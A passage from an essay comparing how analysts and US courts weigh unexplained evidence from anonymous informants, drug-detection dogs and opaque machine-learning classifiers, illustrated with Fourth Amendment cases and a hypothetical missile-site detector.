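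Whether people rely too much on advice depends on how good the advice is, so researchers can measure over-reliance only when they know the right answers. The tasks given to the Army captains and the British officials had no right answers. In the Iraq cases the right answers are known, and they show that people have deferred too much to compartmented sources, but not whether the same people would have deferred more or less to a classifier.

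### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have given analysts the same claim twice, once from a compartmented person and once from an opaque model with the same track record. Such an experiment would test whether analysts treat the two sources alike. The closest existing studies look separately at how analysts use reliability labels and how they use machine advice.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how trust in comments changed when they were labeled as written by a person or by an AI system. Participants' average trust rating was 3.69 for comments labeled as human and 2.93 for those labeled as AI, with two labels for joint work in between. Participants also trusted comments labeled as human more than unlabeled ones, so at least part of the gap came from the human label raising trust. The comments were arguments, some of them fallacious, which readers could assess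 for themselves. An analyst cannot assess the claim that a warehouse holds missiles just by reading it, so the label might matter more to her.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to the military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and varied how competent the adviser was said to be. People who knew a little about AI tended to over-rely on it, while those who knew least were slightly averse to it. The adviser's stated competence also affected how people used the advice. But the participants were members of the public, and the human adviser was an analyst looking at the same kind of evidence, not a spy with separate access to information.

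A proper test would need working analysts and claims whose truth the experimenters know. Suppose each analyst reads 40 reports of missile storage sites, half from an unnamed official and half from a classifier that gives no reasons. Each source has been right in 80 of its 100 earlier checkable reports. The analyst estimates the probability that each site is real, and decides whether to ask for another satellite image or recommend a strike. The experimenters can see whether one source's reports change her estimates more than the other's, and which set of estimates is closer to the truth.

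An analyst who believed the official more than the classifier would not necessarily be biased. She might assume that a case officer had questioned him about this report and that nobody could question the classifier, and that could be a good reason for a higher estimate. The experimenters would have to tell some analysts that nobody could question either one, as when a foreign intelligence service passes on only its conclusions. If those analysts believed both equally, the assumed questioning would explain the gap. If they still believed the official more, they would need some other reason to prefer a person to a machine with the same record.

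## Court rulings: unnamed informants, trained dogs and algorithms

American judges have to explain in public why they believed a source they could not examine, which intelligence analysts rarely have to do. Police who want to search a house because of an informant's tip often withhold his name, and the judge sees only a few sentences about him.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on *probable cause*, roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime. An officer seeking a warrant swears to a written statement, called an affidavit, and a magistrate decides whether it shows probable cause. If a higher court later disagrees, prosecutors generally can't use what the police found, so defendants have a strong reason to attack the source.

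### How the informant knows, and why anyone should believe him

Two Houston police officers swore that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" that a man named Aguilar kept heroin and other drugs at home. They told the magistrate nothing else about the informant. The magistrate issued a warrant. Officers forced their way in and caught Aguilar trying to get rid of a packet of narcotics, and a Texas court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

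In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction and held that an informant could remain unnamed, but that the magistrate must learn some of the circumstances that led the informant to his conclusion. The magistrate must also learn some of the circumstances that led the officer to think the informant credible or his information reliable.

The informant was right about the heroin, but the warrant was still invalid because the Court considered only what the magistrate knew when he signed it. Similarly, a reliabilist would say that one lucky cup of good espresso does not make a bad machine reliable.

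In a footnote, the Court warned of a way around its rule. An officer who merely suspected that someone had drugs could not get a warrant, but he could pass the suspicion to a colleague, who could swear to having received reliable information from a credible person. Intelligence reports that pass through several services carry the same risk, because one service's guess can reach another as credible reporting.

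The Court also cited as an example an affidavit it had accepted in an earlier case. The affidavit, by a Washington detective, in effect included a good source descriptor. The detective's source said he had often bought drugs in a certain apartment, most recently the day before the detective swore the affidavit, and named the hiding places, including under a pillow and on a window ledge. The source had given correct information before, and other sources agreed with him.

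In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court applied the same two questions to a tip that police had partly confirmed. FBI agents followed William Spinelli on five days and saw him enter an apartment in St. Louis that had two telephones. A "confidential reliable informant" had told them that Spinelli was taking bets over those telephones. The Court ruled that this was not enough, because the agents had not explained why they considered the informant reliable or how he knew. The informant might have picked up the story from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar".

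The Court allowed that detail could sometimes make up for a missing explanation. In a 1959 case, an informant had predicted which train a man named Draper would take to Denver and described his raincoat and quick walk. The justices thought a magistrate could reasonably infer that an informant with so much detail had obtained it in a reliable way. Curveball shows the weakness of that inference, since he supplied far more detail than Draper's informant and his account was false.

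Justice White joined the majority but wrote separately about whether an informant's good record is enough for a warrant. If an honest and experienced officer swears only that there is gambling equipment in a house, he can't get a warrant, however often he has been right. White thought it would be strange to give an informant's record more weight. The record is evidence of the informant's honesty, but the magistrate still doesn't know whether the informant saw the equipment or heard about it from someone else. White admitted there was a strong argument for accepting both the officer's word and the informant's, but said the Court's earlier cases ruled it out.

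He also doubted that confirming some details makes the rest much more believable. Suppose an informant says there are drugs in a locked safe, and the building's manager confirms everything about the apartment except what is in the safe. The informant could still have heard about the drugs from a stranger, or guessed. An analyst is in the same position if satellite images show the depot and the railway exactly where the clerk placed them, but not what is in the crates.

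The third line of the argument for opaque models failed for searches under the law in 1969, because vetting and a record were not enough.

### Illinois v. Gates and the overall judgment

In May 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter about a couple named Sue and Lance Gates. The writer claimed that Sue would drive to Florida on 3 May and leave the car to be loaded with drugs, and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it home. A detective found that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach. Federal agents watched Gates land, go to a motel room in his wife's name and drive north the next morning with a woman. A judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car. The writer's only mistake was claiming that Sue would fly home.

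The Illinois courts excluded the evidence because nobody knew who had written the letter or how the writer got the information. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone was not enough, but it dropped the requirement that a tip pass each part of the test separately. It told magistrates to weigh all the circumstances and decide whether there is "a fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place. How the informant knew and whether he is credible still matter, but strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other.

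One of the Court's examples is similar to the argument for trusting opaque models. If an informant is known for the "unusual reliability" of his predictions about certain local crimes, his failure to explain thoroughly how he knew about a particular one should not automatically rule out probable cause. An opaque classifier that has correctly marked 92 of 100 known missile storage sites resembles that informant.

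Gates is weaker support than it looks, however, because the Court did not have to decide how much a record alone could prove. The letter's writer had no record, and the police corroborated the letter by watching the couple do most of what it predicted. The Court also kept the rule that a magistrate may not simply ratify "the bare conclusions of others", and it still considered the Aguilar affidavit inadequate. A detection that consists of a box and a score of 0.94 is a bare conclusion unless the model's test results come with it. With those results, the magistrate can assess the model's reliability but still doesn't know why it marked this building.

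Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought words such as "practical" and "common sense" were code for leniency towards the police. The majority replied that magistrates could still demand whatever assurances they thought necessary.

### Anonymous callers

Police need less evidence to stop someone briefly, or to pat him down for weapons, than to search his house. The standard for a stop is *reasonable suspicion*. On 13 October 1995 an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a young man there who fitted the description, searched him and found a gun. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) that the tip did not justify the search.

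The officers had confirmed the shirt and the bus stop, which anyone passing by could have seen. The Court required a tip to be reliable about the alleged crime, not just about which person it meant. According to LexPlug's study guide *Florida v. J.L.*, the caller also made no predictions that police could have used to test what he or she knew. The CIA officer who doubted Curveball made the same distinction when she said that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to certain places.

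The Court refused Florida's request for an exception for guns. But it left open whether a report of someone carrying a bomb might justify a search without proof that the tip was reliable. This possible exception is compatible with Schmidt and Blatt's argument that higher stakes call for a higher success rate, though it seems to point the other way. The harm from ignoring a true report matters as well as the harm from acting on a false one. Searching a man who has no bomb does far less harm than ignoring one who does, whereas bombing an ordinary warehouse is harder to justify.

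In 2008 a 911 caller reported that a truck had run her off the road in California. Officers found and stopped the truck, smelled marijuana and discovered 30 pounds of it. In *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop by five votes to four, calling it a "close case" (UNC School of Government, 2014). The majority assumed that the caller was anonymous but considered her report reliable enough to justify the stop, because she claimed to be an eyewitness and the police found the truck about where they would have expected it to be. The Court also reasoned that people are less likely to lie to an emergency service that can record and trace their calls.

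Justice Scalia's dissent, which the Cato Institute quotes, called the majority's reasoning a "freedom-destroying cocktail." He argued that any delay before the call gave the caller time to invent a story. According to the Federalist Society's *Navarette v. California*, he also thought the officers' own observations weakened the tip, since they had followed the truck and seen no sign of drunken driving.

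The caller in California had no track record, and the majority believed her largely because her report explained how she knew. An opaque model has a long track record but no explanation for its detections, and none of these cases about human sources involves that combination.

### A dog that cannot explain its alert

A drug-detection dog is a closer parallel. A Florida officer named Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired registration and noticed that Harris was nervous and had an open can of beer. Wheetley walked his dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found pseudoephedrine and other materials for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo was trained to detect. Another study guide, PastPaperHero's *Florida v. Harris*, adds that Wheetley later stopped Harris again and found nothing,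 although Aldo had signalled.

The Florida Supreme Court wanted the state to produce full records in every case that relied on a dog's alert, including a log of how the dog had performed on real searches. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Justice Kagan wrote that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause, unless other evidence conflicts. A recent training course that tested the dog's ability can also be enough. The certificate of Aldo, the dog in *Harris*, had expired, but he and his handler, Wheetley, had completed further training and practised every week.

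Kagan gave two reasons for preferring controlled tests to field records. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the officer doesn't search the car, so nobody records the mistake. If the dog signals but the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs may be well hidden or their smell may remain after someone removed them. In a controlled test, the trainers know where the drugs are.

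Engineers use known sites for the same reason when they count a classifier's misses. But controlled tests can overstate a detector's accuracy, as Shaya found with radar networks that failed on new scenes. A log of real searches is full of errors, but it comes from the conditions in which police use the dog. EPIC's *"Sniff up to snuff," says Supreme Court in Drug-detecting Dog Case* (2013) describes the group's brief in the case, in which EPIC argued for basing investigative techniques on research, testing and data.

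The Court left defendants several ways to attack an alert:

- They can cross-examine the officer or call their own experts.
- They can argue that the certifying body's standards were too lax or its methods faulty.
- They can ask how well the dog or its handler did in the tests, and sometimes how they did in the field.
- They can show that something was wrong with this particular alert, for example because the handler cued the dog, perhaps without meaning to, or because the team was working in unfamiliar conditions.

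The last of these would cover a classifier that nobody had tested on images taken in snow. A handler's cue also resembles the way analysts can teach a model to agree with them.

As with the missile detector, a good test result doesn't show how likely an alert is to be right. Suppose a dog signals at 95 per cent of the cars that contain drugs and 5 per cent of those that don't, which gives its alert a likelihood ratio of 19. If one car in 50 contains drugs, about 28 per cent of its alerts will be right. If the driver's behaviour has already raised the chance of drugs to one in five, about 83 per cent will be. The ruling in *Harris* did not require this calculation, and in *Gates* the justices doubted that putting a number on probable cause would help.

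Aldo is like a classifier in that nobody can say what happens in his brain between the smell and the signal. But people know why a dog might be able to find drugs, since drugs give off molecules that dogs can smell. Trainers can test that link, for instance by checking whether a dog is responding to the plastic bags in which they hide the drugs. If a classifier marks a warehouse because of a faint texture in its roof, people may not be able to name any such link. *Harris* therefore supports relying on a detector whose inner steps are unknown, but only where people already understand why the thing it detects should be connected to its target.

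### Legal scholars on algorithms

Police can use machine learning programs to search government data for people who are likely to be committing crimes. Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, calls these programs automated suspicion algorithms. He asks whether the law on informants and drug dogs can cover them, and concludes that existing doctrine is inadequate.

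Judging suspicion means establishing the facts, such as that a man bought cold medicine at five pharmacies in one day, and then deciding whether they justify suspecting a crime. An informant usually helps with the facts, but Rich points out that an algorithm helps with that second step, the inference, which only people used to make. Where the algorithm's output alone does not justify a search, he wants officers and judges to weigh it with all the other evidence.

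In *Aguilar*, the Court insisted that a neutral magistrate, not the police or an unidentified informant, should draw the inference from the facts. A magistrate who accepts an algorithm's score without its reasons lets the algorithm draw that inference. The same happens to the analyst when the missile classifier outputs "storage site", whereas from a photograph she would see a roof, a yard and a siding and draw her own conclusion.

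Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, is more hopeful. He argues that algorithms could judge probable cause and reasonable suspicion far more accurately than people do, so police would stop and search fewer innocent people. He sees three obstacles: the algorithms must not rely on improper factors such as race, they must consider facts about the individual suspect, and courts would have to express their standards as numbers. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, an article on predictive policing at the American border, accepts that such programs may be more accurate but warns they could weaken the standard of reasonable suspicion and increase unintended discrimination.

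Kiel Brennan-Marquez takes the firmest position against opaque models in *Plausible Cause* (2017). He argues that police must be able to explain why the facts point to wrongdoing, and that a judge must be able to examine the explanation. In the past, requiring an explanation was also a good way to ensure that the police were probably right, but a machine's prediction can now be accurate without anyone being able to explain it. Brennan-Marquez thinks accuracy alone is not enough, because explanations also let judges hold officials to other legal values, such as fairness and privacy.

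His argument is about what officials owe the people they search, so it doesn't show that an unexplained detection is weak evidence. An analyst can accept it and still think a detection makes it more likely that a warehouse contains missiles. The argument matters more to the commander who decides whether to bomb the warehouse, because he may have to account for the deaths of the people inside.

Courts have also tended to reject bare statistics about a group as grounds for searching one of its members. If a survey showed that 60 per cent of the flats in a building contained drugs, a judge would probably not let the police pick one and search it. A classifier's score depends on the particular building, but its error rate applies to a whole class of buildings. The clerk's track record is just as general, though his case officer can also ask him about these eleven crates.

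The Supreme Court doesn't appear to have decided whether a face-recognition match can supply probable cause by itself. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man accused of robbery was entitled to information about the face-recognition system that had led police to him, including its error rates, so that his defence could test the match. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result. Neither the ruling nor the settlement barred police from using face recognition.

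### How far the rulings apply to intelligence

The invented descriptors for the clerk and the missile classifier would fare differently under each ruling. No court has considered anything like either descriptor, so the judgments below apply the rules to them.

| Ruling | The clerk's report | The classifier's detection |
|---|---|---|
| *Aguilar* and *Spinelli* | Says how he knew, but gives only thin support for "reliably" | Fails, because nobody can say how it reached its conclusion |
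| *Gates* | Could pass if other evidence confirmed part of it | Could pass if test results and other evidence were strong enough |
| *J.L.* | Confirming the depot's location would not be enough | Tests must show that it can tell storage sites from similar warehouses |
| *Harris* | Nobody can test him in this way | Could pass in the conditions that the tests covered |

The classifier does better under the later rulings, but a judge decides only whether the police may search, which is often how they find out whether the source was right. An analyst has to judge whether the missiles are there. An alert with a 28 per cent chance of being correct might be enough for a search, but an analyst with the same figure would have to write that missiles were "unlikely" under the scale in Directive 203. The rulings apply quite well to the decision to point another satellite at the building, which is the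 nearest equivalent of a search in intelligence work. They give little support to a strike, because no later hearing can reverse it.

The six rulings are also an unrepresentative sample. Police found something illegal in every case, and people searched without result seldom reach an appeals court because they have no evidence to exclude. Judges therefore mostly see sources who turned out to be right, while the published cases of compartmented spies mostly involve sources who turned out to be wrong, so neither set of cases shows how often such sources are right in general.

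The greatest difference is that a defendant can later challenge a search in court. The Court could be lenient about Aldo's training records partly because Harris's lawyer could cross-examine the officer about them. The owner of a foreign warehouse has no lawyer present when analysts discuss a detection, and often nobody there has both the test records and a reason to challenge them. American courts also sometimes hear only from the government, as they did when the FBI applied to intercept Carter Page's communications. The FBI's inaccurate account of Steele's record went uncorrected through three renewals.
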